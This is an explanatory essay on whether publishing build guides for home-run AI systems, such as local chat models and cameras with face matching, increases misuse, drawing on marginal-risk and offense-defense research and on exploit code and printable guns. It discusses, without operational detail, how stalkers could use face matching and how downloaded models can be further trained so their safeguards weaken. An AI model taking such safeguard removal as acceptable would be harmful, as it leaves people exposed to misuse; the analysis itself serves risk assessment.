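# Publishing instructions for self-built AI systems and the risk of misuse

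## What a self-built AI system is and what its instructions contain

A self-built AI system is one that a person assembles and runs on their own hardware, usually by following instructions published online. Common examples are private chat assistants on laptops, security cameras that detect people in a video feed, and cameras that recognise particular faces. The builder usually downloads an existing model (a program that has learned from data to write text or label images), puts it on a computer with whatever parts the job needs, and adjusts it until it works.

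Instructions of this sort are called *build guides*. Nearly everything in them is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A householder and a stalker can follow the same steps to build the same camera. Whoever publishes a guide cannot tell the two readers apart and, once it is out, cannot monitor or stop either of them. People therefore argue over whether publishing build guides increases misuse or only saves time for readers who would have worked out the steps anyway.

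*Model documentation* is a developer's own account of a model, such as a technical report, a system card or a safety report. It typically covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what dangers turned up. Unlike a build guide, it does not necessarily enable readers to run the model, and companies also write it for models that nobody outside can download. The two kinds of text overlap, however. The documentation for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, includes a list of reasoning settings. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) turned that list into advice for people running the model at home.

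### What a publisher can release

A publisher can put out a whole system or only some layers of it. Each layer spares the reader a different kind of work.

| Layer | What the reader gets | What it spares a reader without skill |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Knowledge that the thing works, and roughly how | Very little |
| Hardware list | Names of parts that work together | Wrong purchases |
| Model weights | The numbers a model settled on in training | Training a model, which few households could afford |
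| Code | The program that runs the model and handles what goes in and out | Programming, though not installation |
| Settings | Values that somebody has already found to work | Trial and error |
| Reference data | Facts about particular people or places, such as named photographs | Collecting them, which programming skill alone cannot replace |
| Step-by-step guide | The order of the work, and cures for common faults | Working out what to do next |
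| Installer | One file or program that carries out the steps | Most of what remains |

The layers often come from different publishers, so someone writing a build guide is mostly joining up other people's work. At the start of July 2026 the non-profit partnership Current AI launched a catalogue of open-source AI. Willison noted in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”* (2026), a running log of AI for home machines, that the catalogue covers 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects from 228 organisations.

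Weights are the most expensive part of that work. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an *open-weight model*, but a beginner can do little with the weights alone. Sandrini (2025), in *Beyond the Cloud*, tested local chat models for translators and found that using models straight from Hugging Face, the leading download site, requires knowledge of a programming language such as Python, several of its libraries and some software engineering. Llamafile, one of the alternatives tested, packages the model and its chat window in a single file that runs on six operating systems.

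Work of this kind is *packaging*, which makes a published model or program easy to install. It saves an expert some time, but it may give a reader who cannot program a system they would otherwise never have had. Packaging has also improved quickly. In early 2025 Sandrini left out LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, and described it as rather difficult to install. By the summer of 2026 the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*, was recommending a video that takes beginners through the same program. The next issue listed a website that recommends models to suit the visitor's computer, so packaging now covers part of the hardware layer too. In October the journalist Cale Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, reported getting an assistant running in about five minutes. Hunt writes for a technology site and is not a typical beginner,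 but someone could take several times as long and still finish quickly.

Willison's experience suggests that settings matter more than they appear to. Qwen 3.8 27B took 21 minutes to produce a first drawing of a pelican on a bicycle because its default setting makes it reason at great length. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse bicycle. A beginner who started with the default might well have given up, and one line about this setting in a guide is enough to prevent that.

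### Local systems and hosted models

A *local system* runs on hardware its user controls, with no company between the user and the model. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's machines, and the user reaches it over the internet. For misuse, the difference that matters is who can see what the user is doing and who can stop it.

The provider of a hosted model usually receives every prompt and can store prompts, search them for signs of harm and close accounts. With a local system, the prompts stay on the user's machine, so no provider can check them for signs that the user is planning to hurt someone. Sandrini values this privacy for translators, who sign confidentiality agreements with their clients, and HRF values it for dissidents, whose prompts could otherwise reach a hostile government.

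A program's label does not reliably show which kind it is. Hermes Desktop, an application for running AI agents, lets people set up a team of bots from their own computer, but HRF warns users to keep sensitive information away from those bots because they run in the cloud, where third parties can see prompts and files. Some services fall between the two kinds. Tinfoil, a privacy company, runs large open-weight models on its own machines inside a sealed area of the hardware and says it cannot read what users type. HRF notes that this is the company's claim and depends on the seal holding. Even if the seal holds, Tinfoil can still switch the service off.

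The developer of an open-weight model has neither power over copies on private computers. A company can withdraw a hosted model from everybody, but if it deletes the download page of an open-weight model, existing copies will still work, even offline, and their owners can share them. Other developers will also have built on the original. Ornith-1.0, a coding model that DeepReinforce released in June 2026, started from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, as Willison recorded. Ornith would be unaffected if Google and Alibaba took those models down.

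*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Somebody who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards that the developer trained into it, without the filters and monitoring on the provider's servers, and can then train the model further. The weights can also carry unwanted behavior. HRF cautions that Qwen 3.8 27B may repeat Chinese state censorship that it picked up during its development, and running the model privately does not remove that.

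### What an ordinary computer could run in late 2026

Memory is the main limit, since a model generally has to fit into a computer's fast memory to run at a usable speed. The "27B" in a model's name means that it has 27 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The full version of Qwen 3.6 27B, released in April 2026, takes up 55.6 gigabytes, or about 16 bits per parameter. Willison ran a 16.8-gigabyte version, with about 5 bits per parameter, which the company Unsloth had made through quantisation, or storing each number less precisely. Quantisation loses some accuracy, but it allows a good laptop to run a model that would otherwise be too large for most laptops.

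Its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, gives a fair idea of what home hardware could do in the second half of 2026. On 16 August, Willison described running a 17-gigabyte version on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a small Nvidia desktop computer built for AI. The model wrote working software, answered questions about a large body of code and marked the positions of two birds in a photograph. Willison judged that a year earlier it would have competed with the best commercial models.

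It ran slowly, though, at 15 to 30 tokens a second for Willison (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 74 and 184 for two of OpenAI's hosted models. Within two days of the release, other enthusiasts had found a way to run it about 72 per cent faster on the Nvidia machine. On a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, the programming site Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet, a hosted model from Anthropic, on some tasks.

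Sources disagree somewhat about how powerful a computer this takes. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, argued in October that any meaningful local AI needs a fairly powerful machine, and that the best versions of the new computers designed for it have 128 gigabytes of memory. Willison thinks 32 gigabytes is enough to run models of about this size alongside other programs. Their targets differ, since Ackerman is asking what it takes to come near the best hosted models. Google's own app runs a smaller, 2.5-gigabyte model on an iPhone, while Kimi K3, among the most capable open-weight models of 2026, needs hardware far too expensive for most homes.

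Models that people can run at home have not been far behind the best models for some time. Using data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. For open-weight models of any size, including those too big to run at home, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

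Much everyday use does not need a frontier model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough for local machines on about a million real chat and reasoning questions, and found that they could handle 88.7 per cent of them. That figure appears to assume that each question goes to whichever local model answers it best; the strongest single model averaged 71.4 per cent across four sets of questions. The models dated from October 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what a home computer could manage a year later. However, the tests used single questions, and long jobs are harder.

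### A home camera, and what would make it recognise people

The ROOT Observer is a home security camera with a published design. Its maker is identified only as Paul in Gregory's article *ROOT Observer* for the official Raspberry Pi magazine. When his parents wanted to check on their house while on holiday, Paul chose Google's cameras for them. He disliked handing the footage to Google, and around the middle of 2025 he began work on an alternative. The camera runs on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a small, cheap single-board computer, and stores all its footage on the device. A model on the device classifies moving objects as people, pets or vehicles, and the owner gets an alert.

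Nearly every layer is public. In *Is Your Camera Spying on You?*, Bild lists the hardware design, the source code, a step-by-step guide and a ready-made file that the builder copies onto a memory card. According to Paul, following the guide takes no programming knowledge. In *Show HN*, arrdalan, one of the two developers of a similar camera called Secluso, says that their graphical installer sets it up in under five minutes with no technical expertise.

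The owner can watch from elsewhere through a relay server, which forwards encrypted video that it cannot decrypt. Whoever runs the relay could cut off remote viewing, though the camera would presumably keep recording. Owners can also run their own relay. The ROOT Observer is therefore almost entirely local, and its maker cannot know what any particular copy is filming.

This camera detects that a person is there, but not who it is. Identifying the person requires *face matching*, which means comparing a photographed face with a collection of named faces. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides the process into two phases. In enrolment, the system reduces each known person's photograph to a template, a compact set of numbers describing the face, and stores it in a database called the gallery. In recognition, it makes the same kind of template from a new face,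 compares it with the stored ones and gives each comparison a similarity score.

To name passers-by, a camera therefore needs matching software and a gallery of labelled photographs, neither of which the ROOT Observer's published detection feature includes. The software is easier to get. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025), a paper on defences against face recognition, notes that open-source projects have made such systems feasible and easy to deploy. The same code works for every user, but each user needs a different gallery, with at least one labelled photograph of each person the system is to identify. Without that photograph, the software can at most detect that the same unknown face has passed again.

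Who can be identified, and by whom, depends on the reference photographs. Governments already hold these in passport, visa, driving licence and police files, which Kim and colleagues mention as a reason for the technology's spread. The largest known face database reportedly contains 50 billion faces. A hobbyist with a camera on the porch has nothing comparable and could not name most of the people walking by. But a stalker who wants to know when a particular person comes home needs only that person's picture, and very likely has several. Withholding a gallery of reference photographs therefore does much to prevent misusers from naming strangers, but very little to protect a victim they already know.

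The kind of photograph also affects how often the system is wrong. According to Kim and colleagues, the best systems missed the right person only 0.13 per cent of the time when the US standards agency NIST tested them by matching border photographs against a gallery of 12.4 million visa pictures. Visa pictures are posed and well lit, but a doorway camera catches people at an angle, in poor light or under a hat, which makes matching harder.

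A face search can also go wrong when the person in front of the camera is not in the gallery. The simple form of search described in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* has no minimum score, so the program always returns the nearest face it has. Deciding when to reject that match is a separate research problem. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) offers one method, which checks how highly other photographs of the supposed match rank in the same search. Mistakes of this kind can do harm even when professionals run the system. HRF reports that police officers in Moscow beat a 15-year-old schoolboy after a face recognition system wrongly flagged him as an 85 to 90 per cent match with a suspected criminal. If an amateur adds matching code to a home camera and leaves out the rejection step, the device will put a name to every face it detects, including the faces of people it has no photograph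 of.

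## When published instructions help attackers more than defenders

A guide to building a camera that recognises faces could help a man track his former partner, but it could also help her work out what the camera can do and how to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed factors for judging which effect is larger. They call people who would misuse published knowledge "attackers" and people who would prevent or limit the misuse "defenders". They wrote about AI research papers, but their factors apply at least as well to build guides, which usually leave the reader less to work out.

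Shevlane and Dafoe compare only how publishing affects deliberate misuse and protection against it. They leave out other benefits, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a guide that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. They offer the framework as one input to that decision.

### Which attackers gain

Publishing a guide doesn't help attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Some attackers can work out the method alone. The more readily they share it, the less publication helps the others, because one skilled attacker can supply many unskilled ones.

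A guide is also useless to attackers who cannot follow it. *Absorption capacity* is a reader's ability to understand and use published knowledge, and it depends partly on the text. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether likely attackers read that kind of publication, and how much money, equipment and further knowledge they would still need. They also ask how easily attackers can use defensive knowledge to improve an attack, since the design of a detector can show them how to get past it. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly distinguishes between a developer making an AI model's parts available and people having the computing power and technical skill to use them.

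The people who gain most from published knowledge are skilled enough to use it but could not have found it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A new scientific idea matters most to strong researchers who would have come close to it but not reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker programmers, since strong ones can often rebuild a program from the paper that describes it. Model weights matter to people who cannot afford to train a model.

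The way instructions are packaged can change how many people are able to misuse them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to track somebody with a home camera. Of these, 600 already have the skill to build a tracking system, 100 could build one only with a guide, and 300 could not follow the guide. Publishing the guide would enable 100 more people, and publishing an installer that 200 of the remaining 300 can use would enable another 200.

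| What is public (invented numbers) | Able to build the camera | Gained from publication | Still unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| A guide | 700 | 100 | 300 |
| A guide and an installer | 900 | 300 | 100 |

The installer triples the number of people who gain, from 100 to 300, though it contains no new idea about cameras or faces. The guide alone increases the number of capable misusers by about 17 per cent, and the guide and installer together increase it by half. Considering only the 600, for whom publication makes no difference, would miss this increase. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this mistake in discussing state propaganda. They note that governments may well manage without published research, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

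The result depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 already had the skill. If 950 did, the argument about guides and installers would concern at most 50 people. The table also treats all misusers as equally dangerous and equally likely to act, and it ignores the time a guide saves the 600. A real estimate would need evidence on all of these.

AI assistants have probably changed the split since 2020. Willison found that by August 2026 a model running on a good laptop could write working software. Such a model can help confused readers follow a guide, which moves people out of the 300, but it can also help people do without the guide, which moves them into the 600. Whether guides now matter more or less depends on which effect is larger and on how often assistants refuse to help. A model without working safeguards may not refuse at all.

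### What defenders need

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A publication can help them by suggesting a defence or warning them of a danger. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the warning is redundant when a technology has one misuse that everybody already expects.

Defenders who learn something new still need people and money to look for a fix, and an effective fix has to exist. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is basic to the system or easy to remove, and whether defenders can detect an attack early enough for detection to help. They also ask how hard it is to spread the fix. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the site's code, but a fix that requires millions of people to change their locks or habits will spread slowly or not at all.

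Lessons from software security may mislead people who publish AI systems. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically, so telling them about the flaw does a lot of good. But many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched.

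Detection is only a partial defense. The team behind Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When the team filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the ones that got past it were harder to catch, unless the detector had many of them to learn from. Detection can also be impractical. Checking for fake voices on the telephone might mean monitoring everybody's calls and flagging some genuine ones.

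Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They reached this conclusion by reasoning about the factors involved, not by counting cases of misuse. Their argument is a good reason to examine a guide before publishing it, but it does not show that any particular guide has done harm.

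### Face matching, where nobody can patch the weakness

Shevlane and Dafoe list facial recognition aimed at vulnerable people among the misuses that researchers feared, but do not analyze this case in detail. A guide to building a home camera with face matching most helps attackers who can follow instructions but could not connect a camera to matching code themselves. It mainly saves time for a competent programmer, who can already find open-source matching code, and offers almost nothing to a government or police force with its own software and photographs. A stalker who has photographs of the victim needs little else besides the guide. Identifying people in a crowd would also require photographs of many strangers.

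The victim has few good defences. She can cover her face, come home by another route or move house, but each of these puts the burden on her, and no company can fix the problem with a software update, as it could a security flaw. She may not know she needs a defence, since a camera that matches faces can look the same as one that only detects people. Some privacy tools alter photographs before people post them online, to confuse matching software, but they do little against a former partner who already has unaltered pictures. Courts and police can act against the person using the camera, though usually only after somebody has noticed it.

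Defenders do gain something from published knowledge about face matching. A lawyer whose client was misidentified by a camera needs to know that a simple program always returns a match. The lawyer can learn this from an explanation of how matching works, without an installer. Publishing the explanation is therefore easier to justify than publishing a finished product that names passers-by, if the aim is to help defenders more than attackers.

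But holding back the product may not work for long. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing research without practical tools often leads other people to make them. They also advise researchers to judge a line of work by what it is likely to lead to, because the flaws of an early version may soon disappear. When OpenAI held back part of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics objected that the model was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Later models were already becoming easier to control when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

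### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed procedure for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk of misuse that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia, even if the answer looks alarming in isolation.

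They tried their six-step test on two threats: automated searches for software flaws, and sexual images of real people made by altering photographs without consent.

| Step | Searching for software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat, the likely misusers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
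| 2. Describe the risk without open-weight models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already existed; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open-weight model | Vast numbers of images, and models that non-experts can use to depict a specific person |
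| 5. Ask how easily society can defend against the addition | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too | With difficulty, since the models run on phones and laptops |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep their better access to good tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Result in February 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

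The result on software flaws is old by this field's standards. It relied on the absence of known cases and on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved a great deal since then, so anyone deciding in late 2026 would have to repeat at least the fourth and fifth steps.

The result for sexual images fits the invented example above. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but it took skill. Once somebody adapts a model for the purpose and shares it, people without that skill can make them too. Kapoor and colleagues think it is no longer feasible to stop the spread of the general models, but they support action against models adapted for this abuse and against those who distribute the images. By the same reasoning, general matching code for cameras, which is already widely available, would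 be less of a concern than a ready-made product for following one person.

Face matching is not among the seven kinds of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, but the steps fit it reasonably well. One specific threat would be a former partner who wants an alert whenever a particular person comes home. The former partner can already watch the house or search through recordings from an ordinary camera, but face matching would remove the need to look. The fourth step would require evidence that people have used a guide to build such a camera and could not have built one without it.

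Few studies complete all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They add that the incomplete analyses are not necessarily wrong, but are insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. A report of no evidence of marginal risk may therefore mean that nobody has measured it.

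Even a completed test does not settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. According to the November framework, a comparison made on the day of release cannot rule out later harm, because users can train the model further and weaken its safeguards.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

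Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In judging how much a publication helps attackers, they consider what attackers would discover or share among themselves without it. They exclude the argument, often made by people who publish risky material, that somebody else would soon have published it.

Suppose two hobbyists have each written the same guide, and each correctly expects the other to publish. Each can say that their own copy adds nobody to the 600 people who already have the skill. Both publish, and 100 more people can build the camera. Each hobbyist was right about their own effect, but a rule against publishing would have prevented the whole increase if both had followed it.

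Courts have faced a similar problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, because otherwise none of them would be.

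A rule works only if people follow it. Mine owners are few and within reach of a court, but anyone in the world can publish a camera guide, and no organization can bind all hobbyists. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that even among AI companies, one can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If 99 hobbyists hold back and the hundredth publishes an equally good guide, the 100 people in the example still gain, and legitimate readers have gone without a guide until then.

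Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a version of this objection. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. That argument is weaker for a hobbyist, who does not usually need to stay ahead of rivals to make cameras safer.

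Even without appeal to a common rule, the claim that one more publication makes no difference is often false. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined this claim in the case of companies that want to weaken their safeguards because a rival's model is already available. Total misuse stays the same only under certain conditions, and each condition has a counterpart for build guides.

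Misusers must know about the alternative. A stalker may never find an obscure code repository but may well find a popular video on the same subject. They must also be able to switch to the alternative easily, which they cannot do if it requires a computer they do not own or is written in a language they do not read. The two publications also must not be more useful together than apart. A guide to a home camera and a guide to matching software could each be fairly harmless, yet together give a reader the whole system. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold for AI models, and there is little reason to expect it to hold more often for guides.

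It also matters whether the other publication exists yet. A publisher can check whether an existing guide is as easy to follow as their own. A guide that somebody might write next year is only a prediction, usually made by someone who wants to publish. Even if the prediction is correct, holding back means that fewer people can do harm until that guide appears. In software security, defenders can use the delay to prepare a repair, but no such repair exists for face matching, so the delay protects people only while it lasts.

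Shevlane and Dafoe's position is therefore better for anyone writing a norm, since a norm that allowed this excuse would restrain nobody. It is less convincing as advice to a single hobbyist when an equally simple guide is already popular. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the existing guide here too, but withholding another one probably protects very few people.

### When each release raises the baseline

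Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the impression a result gives. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. Compared with those models, its marginal risk on that test was close to zero. But the best models, open and closed, also scored within five points of human experts' estimated score, so the marginal risk would look much higher compared with what a novice could do before such models existed.

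Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises as developers release riskier ones. They warn that under a rising baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

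In the invented example, suppose a rule blocks any release that enables more than 50 new misusers. It would block the installer, which enables 200. But ten smaller releases, each removing one obstacle and enabling 20 people, would all pass, and the same 200 people would end up with the camera. Real packaging also tends to improve in small steps. LM Studio became a beginner's program over about a year and a half, and each update may have looked unimportant on its own.

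The AI researcher David Krueger makes this objection in *marginal risk is bs*. A developer can keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller steps, and if ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 per cent. Krueger also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory whose poor security might start a pandemic does not become acceptable because another is equally careless.

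One commenter replied that a small marginal figure can still be accurate. In their example, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 90 per cent chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent with two developers and 89.28 per cent with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because the first two already account for most of the risk. Krueger accepted that the original post's calculation was too simple. However, the example supports the wider complaint as much as it answers it, because each extra developer can truthfully report adding little risk even when disaster is very likely.

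AI companies already use rising baselines. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model in the company's highest risk class. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably check a competitor's abilities and safeguards, since they struggle to assess their own.

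A fixed baseline stops the gradual rise. For one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world with only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, gives reasons against relying on such dates. A fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others ignore it, and it describes the real world less accurately over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

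Another reply is to limit total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable, then judge each addition against that limit. It also recommends strengthening society's defences, which can keep marginal risk low while models improve. Stronger defences help most where a fix exists, so they are more promising against attacks on software than against misuse of people's faces.

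Someone has to track the total risk in order to limit it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now publishes assessments of both overall and marginal risk, and that its board and an oversight trust must approve any assessment in which marginal risk helped to justify going ahead. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, with an exception if competitors had weaker protections. They argue that keeping this promise and then using the exception would have given the company an incentive to call an increase in risk small even when it was not. A hobbyist who publishes a camera guide has no board and cannot add up the risk from everybody else's guides, but can still compare the guide with a fixed baseline, such as what a reader with no programming skill could have built in 2023, instead of with last month's guide.

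## What followed when other fields published instructions

The nearest thing to an experiment on build guides comes from fields where people published working instructions and someone tracked the results. Software security has the most data. Printable guns are a closer match because people also make them at home by following a guide. Two older disputes, over master keys and bird flu, offer almost no data on misuse, but in both, defenders had no quick fix to distribute.

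### Exploit code for software flaws

An exploit is a program or method that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Researchers sometimes publish working exploit code to prove that a flaw is real, or to press the software's maker to fix it. Attackers who could not have written the code can then copy it.

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, published the largest set of figures, using data from the security company Kenna, which paid for the work. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers almost 60,000 flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5 per cent of them, sensors recorded attacks on 3.7 per cent, and 1.3 per cent had both. Attackers therefore used about 20 per cent of the flaws with published code and under 3 per cent of the others. Among the flaws attackers used, those with published code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity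 as those without, at six times as many organisations.

These ratios probably overstate the effect of the code. Researchers and attackers are both likely to prefer flaws in important software, so attackers might have concentrated on the same flaws anyway. Cyentia calls the relationship "fairly loose" when it compares software makers, and four in five flaws with published code had no recorded attack.

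A better comparison is between flaws whose code was published before the patch and those whose code was published after it, because all of them have published code. Attack activity ran an average of 98 days earlier when the code came first. Cyentia also tested whether early code helped defenders. Organisations took an average of 63 days to make repairs when the code came first, against 53 when the patch did. Detection rules also appeared more slowly, which suggests that the earlier activity was not simply the result of security companies detecting attacks sooner.

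Cyentia says it ruled out every other explanation, but it tested only two. Exploit code may come out early mainly for flaws in software whose makers are slow to respond, and attackers might have moved early on those flaws anyway. An earlier volume, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020), tracked 473 flaws that attackers had used. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers had the advantage for 12 of 15 months, compared with 9 of 15 overall. Even so, only 6 per cent of the 473 flaws were used against more than 1 per cent of organisations.

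An older study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), measured attacks directly. It used records from 14 decoy computers connected to the internet to count attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine periods in 2002 and 2003. In the simplest comparison, announcing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. The availability of exploit code made no statistically significant difference. Attackers tried only 44 of the flaws, a small sample for this purpose, and some of the results changed direction with the statistical method. Decoys also cannot record attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

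Arora and colleagues also found that a patch can serve as instructions for attackers. The first attack came an average of 16 days after an announcement that included a patch, but 40 days after one that didn't, presumably because attackers could study the patch to see what it repaired. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with publicly visible repairs and found that in 97.1 per cent of cases the repair was public before the flaw was announced, typically by 18 days, so attackers can still often get this information early.

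Working out an attack from a software patch has traditionally taken skill. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), this is why many attacks have begun only after researchers released a working exploit. A published exploit helps people who can run code but could not have derived it from the patch. AI may be shrinking that group. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, can find a flaw and write a working exploit with little human guidance. If attackers gain wide access to such models, published exploit code will help them less than it did in Cyentia's data.

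Two further studies looked at announcing flaws, with or without exploit code. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) analyzed 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms. When the discoverer told everybody at once instead of telling the software's maker first, attacks began and ended sooner, and the total was about the same. They infer that the public announcement hurried defenders as well as attackers.

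The other is recent and more favourable to openness. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the large US firms that received Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The number that attackers exploited did not rise, and the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4 per cent. However, the firms were disclosing flaws they could repair, and they repaired them as quickly as before. The result is good evidence for finding flaws before attackers do, but little evidence about the effects of handing out attack code.

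Research on timing depends on knowing when attacks began, and the public records are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* For 1,041 of them, the supposed date of the first attack was a day when a catalogue had added a large batch of entries. In their first measurement, 40 per cent of the attack dates were really the dates when somebody had published exploit code. They corrected this error, which would have made attacks seem to follow publication immediately, even where no attack had occurred.

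Build guides resemble exploit code in some ways. Both can be copied for free, and both help people who can follow instructions but not write them. A finished tool can spread in the same way. In 2016, a program called Mirai took over internet-connected devices. SecurityWeek reported that other people produced copycat versions after its source code became public.

But one attacker can run an exploit against thousands of machines, while a home camera covers one doorway, so Cyentia's 15-fold difference cannot serve as an estimate for cameras. The availability of a patch is an even bigger difference. In Ransbotham and Mitra's study, attacks that started earlier also ended earlier, which offset the harm but depended on defenders having a patch to install. Victims of face matching have no patch, so misuse that started earlier would not end any sooner.

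### Printable guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published design files for a gun that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. The files were downloaded more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Designers of 3D-printed guns have mostly presented their work as being about access and resistance. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025) quotes their promise to readers in countries with strict gun laws: "it is our intention to return your right to you."

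Some early fears about 3D-printed guns were exaggerated, at least at first. Walther (2014), in *Printing Insecurity?*, argued that existing arms controls were adequate for these guns as long as someone monitored the technology. For several years the known cases supported this view. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, searched news reports, police announcements and social media, and found 186 cases worldwide between 2014 and August 2023. There were fewer than ten a year until 2020, then the number rose sharply.

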